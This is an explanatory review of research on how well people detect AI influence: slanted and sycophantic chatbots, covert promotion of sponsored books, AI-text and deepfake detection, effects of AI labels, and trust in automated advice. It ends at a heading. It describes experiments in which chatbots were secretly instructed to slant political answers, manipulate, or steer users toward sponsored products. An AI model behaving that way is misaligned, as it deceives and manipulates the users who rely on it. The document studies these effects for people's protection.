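# Human Resilience to AI Influence: What People Can and Cannot Detect

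## What counts as noticing influence, and how it is measured

Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, learn from text and produce text in reply to a prompt. People now ask these chatbots what to buy, how to word a letter and whom to vote for. Before the British local elections of May 2026, nearly 5 percent of voters had already used a chatbot to decide on their vote (Erikson, 2026, *Chatbot Voting Advice Could Help and Harm Voters. Let's Regulate Accordingly*). The answers may be wrong, lean to one side, or serve a sponsor. Researchers who study human resilience to AI influence examine how much of this people detect and whether detecting it helps them. Most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers secretly set a chatbot's slant, let volunteers talk to it, and compare them with volunteers who used a neutral chatbot or none.

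In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) asked a Republican volunteer whether they supported laws to expand multifamily zoning, the rules that reserve parts of a city for buildings with several homes. The volunteer answered "Agree", then had to learn about the topic by talking to a chatbot. The chatbot was GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, with hidden instructions that made its answers lean conservative. The volunteer asked what the term meant and how it differed from low-income housing, and concluded that such laws would help people who cannot afford to buy. The chatbot acknowledged this in one sentence, then raised overcrowding, traffic, falling property values and a loss of community. When the volunteer suggested that expensive buildings in the right place might be all right, the chatbot raised much the same objections to those. The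 volunteer thanked it for its "great points" and changed their answer to "Strongly Disagree".

Those replies may contain nothing false, since opponents of multifamily zoning do say these things. But the case in favour came up mainly because the volunteer raised it.

The transcript records the conversation and the volunteer's two opinions, but not whether the volunteer noticed the slant. Fisher and colleagues asked everyone at the end whether the AI models had seemed biased "in any way", which lets them count people who sensed something. It does not reveal whether those people could say what was slanted, or even in which direction. The two opinions show whether this volunteer's view moved, but not whether the slant moved it, because people may change their minds about zoning after learning anything at all about it. Only a comparison group can show the slant's effect, and only on average. Republicans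 and Democrats who used the neutral chatbot drifted towards supporting the topics that liberals usually back, including zoning, while those who used the conservative one ended up significantly less supportive than the neutral group.

Noticing influence, locating the slant and changing one's mind can also occur separately in ordinary life. NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026) describes Adam Johnson of Morgantown, West Virginia, who spends hours going through his midterm ballot with ChatGPT. He calls it a people pleaser and says it will speak well of whatever the user leans towards, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. He relies on it anyway, and by the end feels nearly ready to vote. He has noticed a general tendency in the system, which is much easier than identifying the sentence that flattered his view of a Senate candidate. Nobody recorded his opinions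 beforehand or knows what he would have concluded from a newspaper, so we can't tell whether ChatGPT changed his views.

### Persuasion, manipulation and slant

Persuasion is any attempt to change someone's belief or choice, and it can be open and based on good reasons. Manipulation hides its aim or exploits weaknesses in judgement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study with 10,101 participants, treats manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's reasoning, and deception as the special case that plants a false belief. It contrasts these with rational persuasion, which supplies relevant facts and leaves the person room to weigh them. The study checks a model's replies for eight cues of manipulation, including appeals to guilt and fear, false promises, false urgency and pressure to conform.

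Slant is one-sidedness that comes from selection, emphasis, framing or ranking, even where each statement is true. The zoning conversation is a clear case of slant. Whether it was also manipulation is less clear. The researchers hid the chatbot's aim from the volunteer, which fits the definition, but the replies themselves contain little that a reader could call a trick. In a second task of the same experiment, on dividing a city budget, Fisher and colleagues found no significant difference between slanted and neutral chatbots in the rhetorical techniques they used. The chatbots differed in which aspects of the budget they emphasized, such as security or fairness, so watching for loaded language would not have helped a user detect the slant.

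Influence can also happen without anyone trying to persuade. Automation bias means using an automated system's output in place of one's own checking, so that the system's errors become the user's errors. A voter who copies a chatbot's table of candidates without opening a single candidate's website shows it, whether or not the table leans. (The experiments on this go back further than chatbots and concern errors more than slant.)

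Media literacy and AI literacy might both help. Media literacy is the ability to judge a message's source, evidence and purpose. Lisa Veldran, a retired city council staffer, applied it when she told NPR that people should ask who pays to build these chatbots and what their goal is. AI literacy is knowledge of how AI systems produce their output and how that output can fail or be steered. Tyler Black, who works in software in Nashville, knows that chatbots make things up, so he checks one chatbot's answers against another's. Rafael Batista, a Johns Hopkins researcher whom NPR consulted, thinks this is better than asking the same model twice but has seen no evidence that it works.

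### Why influence is not in itself harm

A change of opinion looks the same in the data whether it follows a good argument or a bad one. We can't tell from the zoning volunteer's move from "Agree" to "Strongly Disagree" whether their new view is better or worse.

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish process harm from outcome harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, because manipulation fails to respect a person's ability to deliberate, which is objectionable even if the attempt fails. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt succeeds and the new belief or choice runs against the person's own interest. The European Union's AI Act also focuses on outcomes, banning manipulative techniques only where they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. Measured influence is also a poor guide to the method used. In the policy conversations of the DeepMind study, a model instructed to manipulate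 used at least one of the eight cues in 30.3 percent of its replies, compared with 8.8 percent for a model that had a covert goal but no such instructions. Their effects on participants' beliefs or actions did not differ significantly.

A chatbot's effect also depends on what it replaces. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) points out that much ordinary political advocacy is selective or misleading, so a talkative chatbot could leave a citizen better informed than campaign leaflets would. That depends on the chatbot's accuracy, which varied widely between the models tested. A less ambiguous case arose before the 2025 Dutch parliamentary election, when the country's data protection authority found that chatbots vastly over-recommended two of fifteen parties, as Erikson recounts. A voter whose views fit another party gets bad advice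 from such a chatbot.

### How strongly chatbots persuade

Conversations with AI can have large effects by the standards of political messaging. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) had 76,977 British adults talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues and rate their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 11.8 points relative to a control group. Conversation was 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, and between 36 and 42 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained a month later. In 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues compared newer models with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The debaters, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions, moved opinion by 8.3 points, and the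 AI moved it by 4.6 points more. The canvassers raised the average gift to Save the Children by about 7 pence out of a £1 bonus, and the AI raised it by about 21. When the researchers limited the AI to human typing speed and message length, it only tied with debaters who had trained against it, so its advantage seems to come from the number of claims it makes. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinion had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9. The participants were paid volunteers, their conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes, and the models were instructed to persuade, so an ordinary chat about the news may well have less effect.

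### Telling good from bad: signal detection theory

Suppose a researcher asks people to pick out the misleading messages from a mix of misleading and sound ones, and they pick out more after a training course. They may have become better at telling the two kinds apart, or they may have become more inclined to call any message misleading. Signal detection theory is the standard way to separate these explanations. Stafford explains in *Helping people spot misinformation* that it grew out of the study of radar operators in the Second World War. An operator who reports every blip as a plane never misses a plane, but the reports are useless because they don't distinguish planes from other blips.

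The theory needs two numbers. The hit rate H is the share of misleading items that a person calls misleading. The false-alarm rate F is the share of sound items that the person calls misleading. The picture behind the mathematics is that every item arouses some degree of suspicion. Suspicion of sound items scatters in a bell curve around a low value, suspicion of misleading items scatters in an equally wide bell curve around a higher one, and the person says "misleading" whenever suspicion passes a threshold. Two quantities then describe the person:

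d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the centre. A proportion of 50 percent gives 0, and 84 percent gives about 1. The formulas follow from placing the centre of the curve for sound items at −d′/2, the centre of the curve for misleading items at +d′/2, and the threshold at c. If H is the share of misleading items above the threshold and F is the share of sound items above it, then z(H) = d′/2 − c and z(F) = −d′/2 − c. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives d′ = z(H) − z(F), and adding them gives c = −[z(H) + z(F)]/2.

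The gap between the two curves, d′, measures discrimination, the ability to tell misleading content from sound content. A d′ of zero means the person does no better than guessing. The criterion c measures response bias, the person's general readiness to call content misleading, whether or not it is. It is zero when the threshold sits midway between the curves and negative when the person tends to call content misleading.

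In a made-up example, people call 70 percent of misleading items and 30 percent of sound items misleading before they take a course. Since z(0.70) is 0.52 and z(0.30) is −0.52, d′ is about 1.05 and c is 0. After the course, the figures are 80 and 42 percent. The z values are now 0.84 and −0.20, so d′ is about 1.04 and c is about −0.32. For comparison, the table includes a course that, unlike this one, improved judgement.

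| | Hits | False alarms | d′ | c | Correct out of 100 misleading and 100 sound items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 30% | 1.05 | 0 | 140 |
| After training | 80% | 42% | 1.04 | −0.32 | 138 |
| After a course that improves discrimination | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 | 160 |

Graduates of the first course catch more misleading items but are no better at telling them from sound ones. How much this matters depends on how many of the items they read are misleading. If 100 items in 1,000 are misleading, graduates catch ten more of those but also reject 108 more of the sound ones. This may be a fair trade where missing even one misleading item would do great harm, but it isn't what people usually mean by better judgement. Researchers disagree about whether real training courses do any more than this.

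The same arithmetic shows that a detection rate alone can mean little. In the zoning experiment, 54 percent of people with a slanted chatbot called it biased. Fisher and colleagues were interested only in misses, so they kept everyone with the neutral chatbot in the analysis, whatever they had answered. If 54 percent of that group had also said "biased", d′ would be zero, and the detection rate would reflect a general distrust of chatbots. If only 20 percent had said so, d′ would be a respectable 0.94 or so.

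Slant is also harder to score with this method than false news, because someone has to decide what counts as unbiased. The neutral chatbot in that experiment refused to take a stance on 76 percent of the statements in a standard political questionnaire, but it still shifted participants from both parties towards the liberal side on zoning. If a volunteer called it biased, that answer would be scored as a false alarm, even though the volunteer might be right.

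### Asking people what they noticed

Changes in people's opinions or choices are easier to measure than their awareness of being influenced, since a researcher can compare opinions before and after or watch what people choose. Awareness can't be observed directly, and each way of measuring it distorts it somewhat.

The gentlest way to test whether people noticed an influence is to ask an open question, such as what they made of the advice, because it doesn't suggest that the advice was biased. But people leave out things they noticed and thought unimportant, so failing to mention an influence is weak evidence that they missed it. Researchers also have to decide whether a vague answer counts as noticing. People can also notice the content without recognising its purpose. In *Ads that Talk Back* (2024), an experiment with chatbots that worked advertisements into their answers, between 67 and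 88 percent of participants noticed products or brands, depending on the version. Fewer recognised them as advertising, and one participant remarked only that the brand was trustworthy.

Ratings of how biased or honest a chatbot was, given on a scale, are easier to compare. But the question itself can prompt suspicion in people who had none. The best check on this is the answers of people who had a neutral chatbot, which is one more reason to report them. Ratings also partly reflect general approval. In the fundraising study, the AI had instructions to use one strategy, giving facts about what a donation achieves. Participants, whether or not they donated, rated it above the canvassers on all seven strategies in the questionnaire, and Hackenburg and colleagues suspect that some of this is just the feeling of having been convinced. In their political conversations, listeners' sense that their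 partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (r = 0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

In a flagging task, people mark anything suspicious while they read or chat. The method does not rely on memory, and it records which sentence drew attention, so researchers can use both hits and false alarms in the formulas above. But ordinary users are not asked to look for slant. Someone who is looking for it will probably find more than someone who wants a recipe or a voting guide, so flagging rates are best read as close to the upper limit of what ordinary users would notice.

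In the most demanding test, people have to name what the system was promoting. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, designated a random fifth of an e-book catalogue as sponsored and let people choose a book with a chatbot's help. They then asked participants whether they had perceived any bias or promotional steering and, if so, which books the system had favoured. Each participant's score was the share of the books they named that were sponsored, with zero for anyone who had perceived no bias. When the chatbot promoted sponsored books without disclosure, the average score was 17.9 percent. Only 22.3 percent of these participants reported any bias, but among those who did, an average of 80.1 percent of the books they named were sponsored.

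In another version of the experiment, participants received a warning and saw a "Sponsored" label beside each promoted book, yet the average score was only 35.1 percent. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have connected the labels with the question about bias. Someone who considers open advertising fair would answer "no bias" and score zero, even if she noticed every label. A low score on this measure can therefore mean that people missed the influence or that they noticed it but didn't consider it bias.

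All four methods share a timing problem. Asking participants about bias before they give their final opinion may change that opinion, so researchers tend to ask afterward and rely on memory. Comparing people who noticed a slant with people who did not is also unreliable, because the two groups may have differed from the start. Those who noticed may already have disliked the chatbot's conclusion and would have resisted it anyway. Testing whether noticing protects people requires an experiment that randomly varies awareness, for instance by warning a random half of the participants.

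## Telling AI-made messages from human ones, and what labels change

People who open ChatGPT know that software will answer, but they usually have to work out for themselves whether AI produced a dating profile, a news article or a video of a politician. Researchers test this ability by showing people a mix of human and AI-made items and asking which is which. Guessing between the two gives an accuracy of about 50 percent, and in many studies people do little better.

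### Misleading cues in text

In *Human heuristics for AI-generated language are flawed*, Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman (2022) ran six experiments in which 4,600 people read self-descriptions of the kind found in job applications, dating profiles and Airbnb host pages. Real users had written some, and language models from before ChatGPT had written the rest. In the three main experiments, participants were right 50 to 52 percent of the time, and chance was 50 percent. Offering money for correct answers didn't help (51.6 percent), and neither did immediate feedback (51.2 percent).

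Participants agreed with each other more often than they would have by guessing. They shared mistaken ideas about how AI writes. Grammatical errors made them slightly more likely to suspect AI, although texts with errors were 15 percent less likely to be AI-made. They also took long words and unusual word pairs as signs of AI, but both were more common in the human texts. They took talk of family and the use of "I" as signs of a human writer, but neither was significantly linked to the real source.

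Jakesch and colleagues asked a separate group to mark texts that were repetitive or made no sense, without asking who had written them. A simple rule based on those marks identified the source with 58.8 percent accuracy. People could see some of the useful signs, but they relied on less useful ones when asked who wrote the text.

Someone who knows which cues people trust can use them to deceive. The researchers trained software to predict which self-descriptions readers would think were written by humans, then used it to select AI-written ones. Readers judged 65.7 percent of these to be human-written, compared with 51.7 percent of the self-descriptions that humans had written.

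### Readers who know the style

Some people who often use LLMs for writing are far better at detecting AI text. For *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) hired freelancers to read articles from publications such as the *New York Times*, mixed with an equal number that an LLM had written under the same headlines. Four readers who seldom or never used LLMs for writing labeled 56.7 percent of the AI articles as AI-written, but also about 52 percent of the human ones, for a d′ of roughly 0.1. Five readers who often wrote or edited with LLMs correctly identified 92.7 percent of the AI articles and mislabeled about 4 percent of the human ones, for a d′ above 3. The first group was nearly as confident as the second, averaging 4.03 out of 5 against 4.39.

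One of the first people Russell and colleagues recruited edited LLM text every day and was almost perfect at telling AI text from human text, so they looked for four more people with similar backgrounds. All four did similarly well, and none of the five had received training or feedback. Practice probably explains most of their accuracy, though people with a good ear for prose may also be more likely to take up such work.

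The experienced readers mentioned vocabulary in about half of their explanations. They knew which words LLMs overuse, such as "testament" and "crucial", whereas the inexperienced readers distrusted any fancy word and took a neutral tone as a sign of AI. The experienced readers also noticed groups of exactly three examples, vaguely optimistic endings, and expert quotations that all matched the style of the article. Human reporters repeat "says", where a model tends to switch to "notes" or "explains".

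Russell and colleagues tested whether these cues could be removed. They turned the readers' tips into a guidebook and told o1-pro, an OpenAI model from 2024, to write articles that avoided everything in it. The readers then mentioned vocabulary in 42.3 percent of their correct explanations, down from 57.1 percent for ordinary o1-pro articles, but other signs remained. The five readers' majority vote was wrong on only one of 300 articles, which included these and a set that GPT-4o had paraphrased.

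Individual readers were less reliable than the group's vote. One reader, who had caught at least 86.7 percent of the AI articles in each earlier round, treated contractions and slang as proof of a human author. That reader caught 16.7 percent of the ordinary o1-pro articles and none of those written with the guidebook. Someone reading the news alone doesn't have four other experienced readers to outvote such a mistake. These scores are good evidence that the skill can be learned, but weaker evidence that anyone's skill is up to date, because models have changed a great deal since o1-pro.

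### Faces, voices and video

Deepfakes are AI-made or AI-altered images, recordings and videos that pass for real ones. The broadest figures on how well people recognise them come from a meta-analysis, a study that pools the results of earlier ones. Diel, Lalgi and colleagues (2024), in *Human performance in detecting deepfakes*, combined 56 papers with 86,155 participants and counted AI-written text as a deepfake too. Their preprint, *As good as chance*, gives these averages, for which chance is 50 percent:

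| Material | Accuracy | Range of uncertainty | Number of results pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voices | 62.1% | 38.2–83.2% | 8 |
| Video | 57.3% | 47.8–66.6% | 26 |
| Images | 53.2% | 42.1–64.6% | 18 |
| Text | 52.0% | 37.4–65.9% | 15 |

All four ranges include 50 percent, so the results are compatible with guessing. The range for voices is so wide that it rules out almost nothing. *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which people recognised fake speech in a standard accent about 70 percent of the time. In the paper's own experiment, British participants watched a deepfake of a woman who claimed to have witnessed a crime. They thought the video was more likely to be fake when she had a British accent than when she had an Indian one, perhaps because flaws are easier to hear in a familiar accent.

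*Are humans able to discriminate between real and deepfake faces?* (Stockner, Convertino and colleagues, 2026) pooled 36 studies of still images and found that people were 56.1 percent accurate, which is reliably above chance but of little practical use. People did better with real faces than with fake ones. Diel and colleagues likewise put the chance of catching a deepfake at only 39 percent, even though overall accuracy was above 50 percent. This pattern suggests that people are biased towards calling things real.

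People can also be suspicious of authentic videos. *Experiment reveals limited ability to spot deepfakes, even with prior warnings* (Hedrih, 2024) describes a British study in which people who watched only authentic videos were almost as likely to report something unusual as people whose set included a deepfake. When participants had to pick the deepfake out of five videos, 21.6 percent chose correctly, compared with the 20 percent expected by chance.

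Short training can help people detect AI-generated faces. Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers' detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, tested ordinary people and super-recognisers, who are exceptionally good at remembering faces. A five-minute lesson pointed out common flaws in the hair and teeth of AI faces. According to Particle.news' *Five-Minute Training Improves Detection of AI-Generated Faces, Study Finds*, ordinary people identified 31 percent of the AI faces without the lesson and 51 percent with it, while super-recognisers went from 41 to 64 percent. Guessing would give 50 percent, so the lesson brought ordinary people from below chance to about chance. These percentages count only the AI faces, so part of the gain may come from people becoming more inclined to call any face AI-generated.

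Lessons about visual flaws also go out of date. The faces in that study came from a generator called StyleGAN3, and UNSW's *People are overconfident about spotting AI faces, study finds* (2026) warns that familiar examples of bad AI faces no longer resemble what the best systems produce. In ANU's *Humans trained to spot AI faces in the battle against deepfake fraud* (2026), Amy Dawel of the Australian National University says that looking for a sixth finger or odd earrings has had limited success, partly because fraudsters may avoid pictures with obvious flaws. Her team instead taught people to look at the face as a whole, since AI faces tend to be more symmetrical, better proportioned and more attractive than real ones. These tendencies may outlast particular glitches, but a developer could presumably train a generator to make plainer faces. ANU's sample faces also come from StyleGAN3, so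 it is uncertain how well the training works on newer generators.

Efforts to improve detection bring modest gains. Stockner and colleagues found that people averaged 62.2 percent accuracy in experiments designed to help them recognise fake faces, and Diel and colleagues found 65.1 percent for methods that included feedback and AI support. Somoray, Miller and Holmes described the results as mixed in *Human Performance in Deepfake Detection*.

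### What changes when people know the source

If people can't reliably recognise AI-made messages, labels could identify them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested whether a label weakens a message's influence. GPT-4o wrote arguments for four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes, and each of 1,601 Americans read one. Some participants were told that an expert AI model had written it, some that a human policy expert had, and the rest weren't told who wrote it.

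Support for the policies rose by an average of 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. With the AI label, it rose 1.04 points less than with the human label and 0.11 points more than with no label, and neither difference was significant. Compared with no label, the margin of error leaves room for the AI label to have removed at most about 1.7 points. Participants' ratings of the message's accuracy and their willingness to share it didn't differ significantly either. (Older participants were something of an exception, since the AI label moved them about 3 points less than the human label did.)

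The label made almost no difference to how persuasive the messages were, even though people noticed and believed it. In the AI-label group, 94.6 percent believed that AI was the author, compared with 31 percent of people who saw no label.

That makes some sense, because readers can't learn from an AI label whether the facts are right, who wanted the message written, or what they hoped to gain. A lobbyist can write a misleading argument with or without AI, and an honest campaigner can use AI too. Gallegos and colleagues had corrected any factual errors in the messages in this experiment, so readers who dismissed an argument because of its label would have missed sound information. Information about the aim behind a message seems to matter more. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports that people find a chatbot less persuasive after a warning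 about its political bias.

Some studies have found that people judge messages more harshly when told that AI wrote them. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the research, describes one in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as written by AI rather than by a human. But people can call an argument unpersuasive and still be influenced by it. In another study from the survey, people who learned that AI had written some advice thought the source less competent, yet were just as willing to use the advice or pass it on.

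An AI label might matter more in a conversation, because people may care more about whom they are talking to than about who wrote a paragraph. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, had GPT-4o argue with 955 people about a conspiracy theory or another belief that experts reject. Half of the conditions presented the model as an AI and half as an "expert". Confidence in conspiracy theories fell by about 10 points and confidence in the other beliefs by about 5, with no significant difference between the two descriptions. Among people who had talked to the "expert", 45 percent later wrote about it as a human and 21 percent suspected an AI. Excluding those who suspected an AI didn't change the result.

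A later study, *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs* (Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues, 2026), found that the label did matter. People debated COVID-19 conspiracy theories with a chatbot, and some were told that they were talking to a human. Confidence in the conspiracy theory fell by about 13 points with the human label and about 7 with the AI label. Participants also saw the supposed human as more neutral. Ballot and colleagues had expected the AI label to work better, because they thought people would feel less judged by a machine. They suggest that the result could be because health is more personal than the usual conspiracy topics, and because people have become warier of chatbots since the earlier study. Either could be true, but the two studies differ in too many ways to separate these explanations. In both studies, the AI argued against false beliefs, so a label that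 makes people resist it more would leave them worse informed.

### Videos that people know are fake

A label should matter more for a deepfake video, because it tells viewers that the event they are watching never happened. The EU's AI Act requires anyone who uses an AI system to make a deepfake image, recording or video to disclose that the content is artificial, according to the wording quoted in *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026).

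Clark and Lewandowsky showed people a video in which a fictional local official appears to admit taking a bribe. In one experiment, 32 of the 37 people who saw the deepfake without a warning concluded from it that he was guilty. Of the 34 who were warned beforehand that this particular video was a deepfake, 16 still did. In a control group, where the noise of a slot machine drowned out the confession, only 5 of 48 thought the video showed he was guilty.

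Some people who ignored the warning may not have believed it, but that can't be the whole explanation. In an earlier experiment with the same video, 52 of the 75 people who received the warning said they thought the video was fake, and 28 of those 52 still relied on it to find Carter guilty. A fake confession gives no reason to believe in guilt, though it doesn't prove innocence either, and participants could have answered "impossible to say".

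The fictional setting complicates this. Participants judged an invented man from an invented video, and some may have treated the confession as part of the story they were supposed to accept. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge that they can't rule this out. With a real politician, viewers would have other information to judge him by.

Spearing and colleagues found much the same in two larger experiments, each with 1,250 people. Their deepfake witness accused a politician of a hit-and-run, and their warning also described the content as "likely to be false". The warning lowered people's belief in the politician's guilt, but it stayed well above that of people who hadn't seen the video. One possible reason is that people who discard the accusation have no other explanation of who was driving.

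People can also keep disliking someone because of a video they no longer believe. PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes research in which fact-checks made people less likely to think that political deepfakes were real, but did nothing to repair the politicians' reputations. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

Clark and Lewandowsky also tried a general warning that deepfakes exist, which didn't mention the video that followed. It didn't make people significantly more likely to think the video was fake, but it made them less sure that Carter was guilty, including when the video was real. They advise against general warnings because such warnings may create distrust.

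## How people come to trust automated advice

An AI label seldom makes a message less persuasive, and people who know that software wrote some advice still have to decide how far to believe it. Engineers faced the same problem with autopilots and factory controllers long before chatbots existed. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review that is still a standard reference, defines trust as the attitude that a system will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is an act, such as leaving the autopilot on or taking the medicine that a chatbot recommends.

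Trust makes reliance more likely but doesn't guarantee it. A person may copy an answer from a chatbot they distrust because a letter is due in the morning, or not use one they trust because doing the work alone is quicker. Researchers who only ask people how much they trust a system therefore don't learn what they will do with its advice.

People can rely on automation too much or too little. Lee and See call inappropriate reliance "misuse" and give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew didn't step in when its navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The opposite failure is "disuse", as when operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers that could have helped them. Making people more suspicious of automation reduces misuse but risks more disuse.

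### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See argue that people base their trust on a system's performance, process and purpose. Performance is what the system does and how reliably. Process is how the system works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it. People also infer one of these from another. An operator who has watched a controller work well for years will probably assume that its method is sound, and one who knows what the designers intended may guess how well it will perform.

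People usually ask a chatbot questions because they don't know the answers, so they never discover many of its errors. A navigation system's failure, by contrast, becomes obvious when the ship runs aground. Suppose a chatbot gets 20 of 100 answers wrong and its user catches five of the errors. From experience, the user would estimate that the chatbot is right 95 percent of the time, when the true figure is 80 percent. More experience won't correct this estimate if the user keeps missing the same kinds of error.

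Process is hard to judge too. Few users know how an LLM arrives at an answer, and if they ask the chatbot to explain, its explanation is also generated text and may not describe what happened inside the model. Purpose is hard to judge because users may know which company runs a chatbot but not what instructions it has received. In the experiment by Salvi and colleagues, most people whose chatbot secretly promoted sponsored books reported no bias.

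Lee and See cite research on personal relationships in which trust based on someone's motives was less fragile than trust based only on reliable behaviour. If the same holds for chatbots, a user who wrongly believes a chatbot is on their side may keep trusting it even after several visible mistakes.

### The person, the situation and past experience

Hoff and Bashir (2015), in their review *Trust in Automation*, divided trust by its source. Dispositional trust is a person's lasting tendency to trust automation, which varies with culture, age and personality. Situational trust depends on the task, the risk, and the person's workload and confidence at the time. Learned trust comes from a system's reputation and then from using it. Pak (2017), in *Does the domain of technology impact user trust*, considered this framework the most detailed on how trust might vary between subject areas.

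Lee and See cite evidence that people who readily trust others are no more gullible than the rest. In one experiment, people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation caught 53.4 percent of an automated system's failures, compared with 18.7 percent for those who scored low. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to what a system can do. However, an attentive operator could see the failures in that experiment, and many of a chatbot's errors are not visible even to an attentive user.

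*Putting ChatGPT's Medical Advice to the (Turing) Test* (2023) illustrates situational trust. It asked people whether they could trust a health chatbot with various tasks, and 79.6 percent agreed for logistics such as scheduling appointments, 63.3 percent for preventive care, 38.8 percent for advice on symptoms and 38.3 percent for advice on treatment. Respondents trusted the chatbot less when more was at stake, at least when a questionnaire set the tasks side by side. In use, a chatbot answers questions about appointments and dosage in the same window and tone, so users have to remember that the stakes differ.

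Learned trust can carry over to tasks where it isn't deserved. Someone who has used a chatbot for months to polish emails has had plenty of good results, which they could judge for themselves. Those results are weak evidence that it can correctly identify drug interactions. Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how closely trust follows a system's separate functions, and temporal specificity for how closely it follows changes over time. Chatbots make both difficult because they take on almost any task and companies regularly replace the model behind the same name.

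### Appropriate reliance

Appropriate reliance means accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. Following wrong advice is overreliance, and rejecting right advice is underreliance. To measure how well someone does this, researchers need to know how the person responded to both right and wrong advice.

Suppose that a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 80 right. A user accepts 95 percent of the right answers, which is 76, and 85 percent of the wrong ones, which is 17. The user accepts 93 answers in all. The gap between 95 and 85 percent, 10 points, measures the user's discernment. Here are three other users of the same chatbot:

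| User | Right answers accepted (of 80) | Wrong answers accepted (of 20) | Total accepted | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The user in the example | 76 | 17 | 93 | 10 points |
| Accepts everything | 80 | 20 | 100 | 0 points |
| Accepts four in five at random | 64 | 16 | 80 | 0 points |
| Usually recognises wrong answers | 76 | 4 | 80 | 75 points |

The last two users each accept 80 answers from a chatbot that is right 80 times, so their overall reliance matches its accuracy. But the random user can't tell which answers to reject and would do better to accept them all, unless they could replace the rejected answers with better ones. Lee and See separate calibration, the match between trust and a system's capabilities, from resolution, which is how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. A person's average trust can therefore match a system's accuracy even when they trust the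 wrong answers.

The user in the example rejects seven answers, four of which are right. This raises the accuracy of the answers they accept from 80 to about 82 percent. In signal detection terms, if rejecting a wrong answer counts as a hit, the hit rate (H) is 15 percent and the false alarm rate (F) is 5 percent. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6 and a criterion of about 1.3, so this user has a little ability to tell wrong answers from right ones and is very reluctant to reject any.

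This reluctance may be reasonable. If the user would get only 50 of the 100 questions right alone and can't check the answers, accepting all of them is much better than accepting none. The user will then accept some wrong answers but still benefit overall. Overreliance becomes a mistake when the user could have spotted the error, or when one wrong answer does more harm than many right ones do good.

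### When people avoid algorithms and when they prefer them

Psychologists have found that people sometimes listen to computers too little and sometimes too much. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) had people choose whether to stake their bonus on forecasts from a statistical model or from a human, for instance about how well business students would do. In some of the experiments, the human forecaster was the participant. Before choosing, some people watched the model make forecasts and saw how they turned out. These people were less willing to bet on the model than those who hadn't watched it, even when they had seen it outperform the human. They seemed to forgive a person's mistakes more easily than the model's.

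Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, found the opposite preference. Their participants made an estimate, such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then received advice and could revise it. The advice was the same for everyone, but the researchers attributed it to an algorithm for some and to other people for the rest. They measured its influence as

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

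The weight a person gives to advice measures how far they move from their first guess toward it, from 0 for ignoring the advice to 1 for adopting it completely. Someone who first guesses 70 kilograms, is advised 80 and settles on 74 has moved 4 of the 10 kilograms, a weight of 0.4. Participants gave the advice more weight when they thought it came from an algorithm.

These findings can be reconciled because Logg and colleagues' participants hadn't seen the algorithm make mistakes, while Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion among people who had. Logg and colleagues found that the preference for algorithms weakened when people had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. It was also weaker among professional forecasters, who gave the algorithm's advice less weight than laypeople did and were less accurate as a result.

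A chatbot meets the conditions for algorithm appreciation more often than those for algorithm aversion, because its users often lack expertise in the question and seldom see a clear record of how accurate its past answers were. Aversion could still protect people from an unreliable chatbot, but only if they notice its errors.

The quality of the reasons an AI gives can also affect whether people follow its advice. *Tailored to you* (2026) describes an experiment by Landes and colleagues that varied how well an AI system justified its moral advice, and people seldom adopted the badly justified advice. This is good evidence that people don't accept AI advice indiscriminately. But a model can also write a persuasive justification for a wrong answer, and rejecting poor arguments doesn't protect people from that.

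### Accurate and inaccurate medical answers

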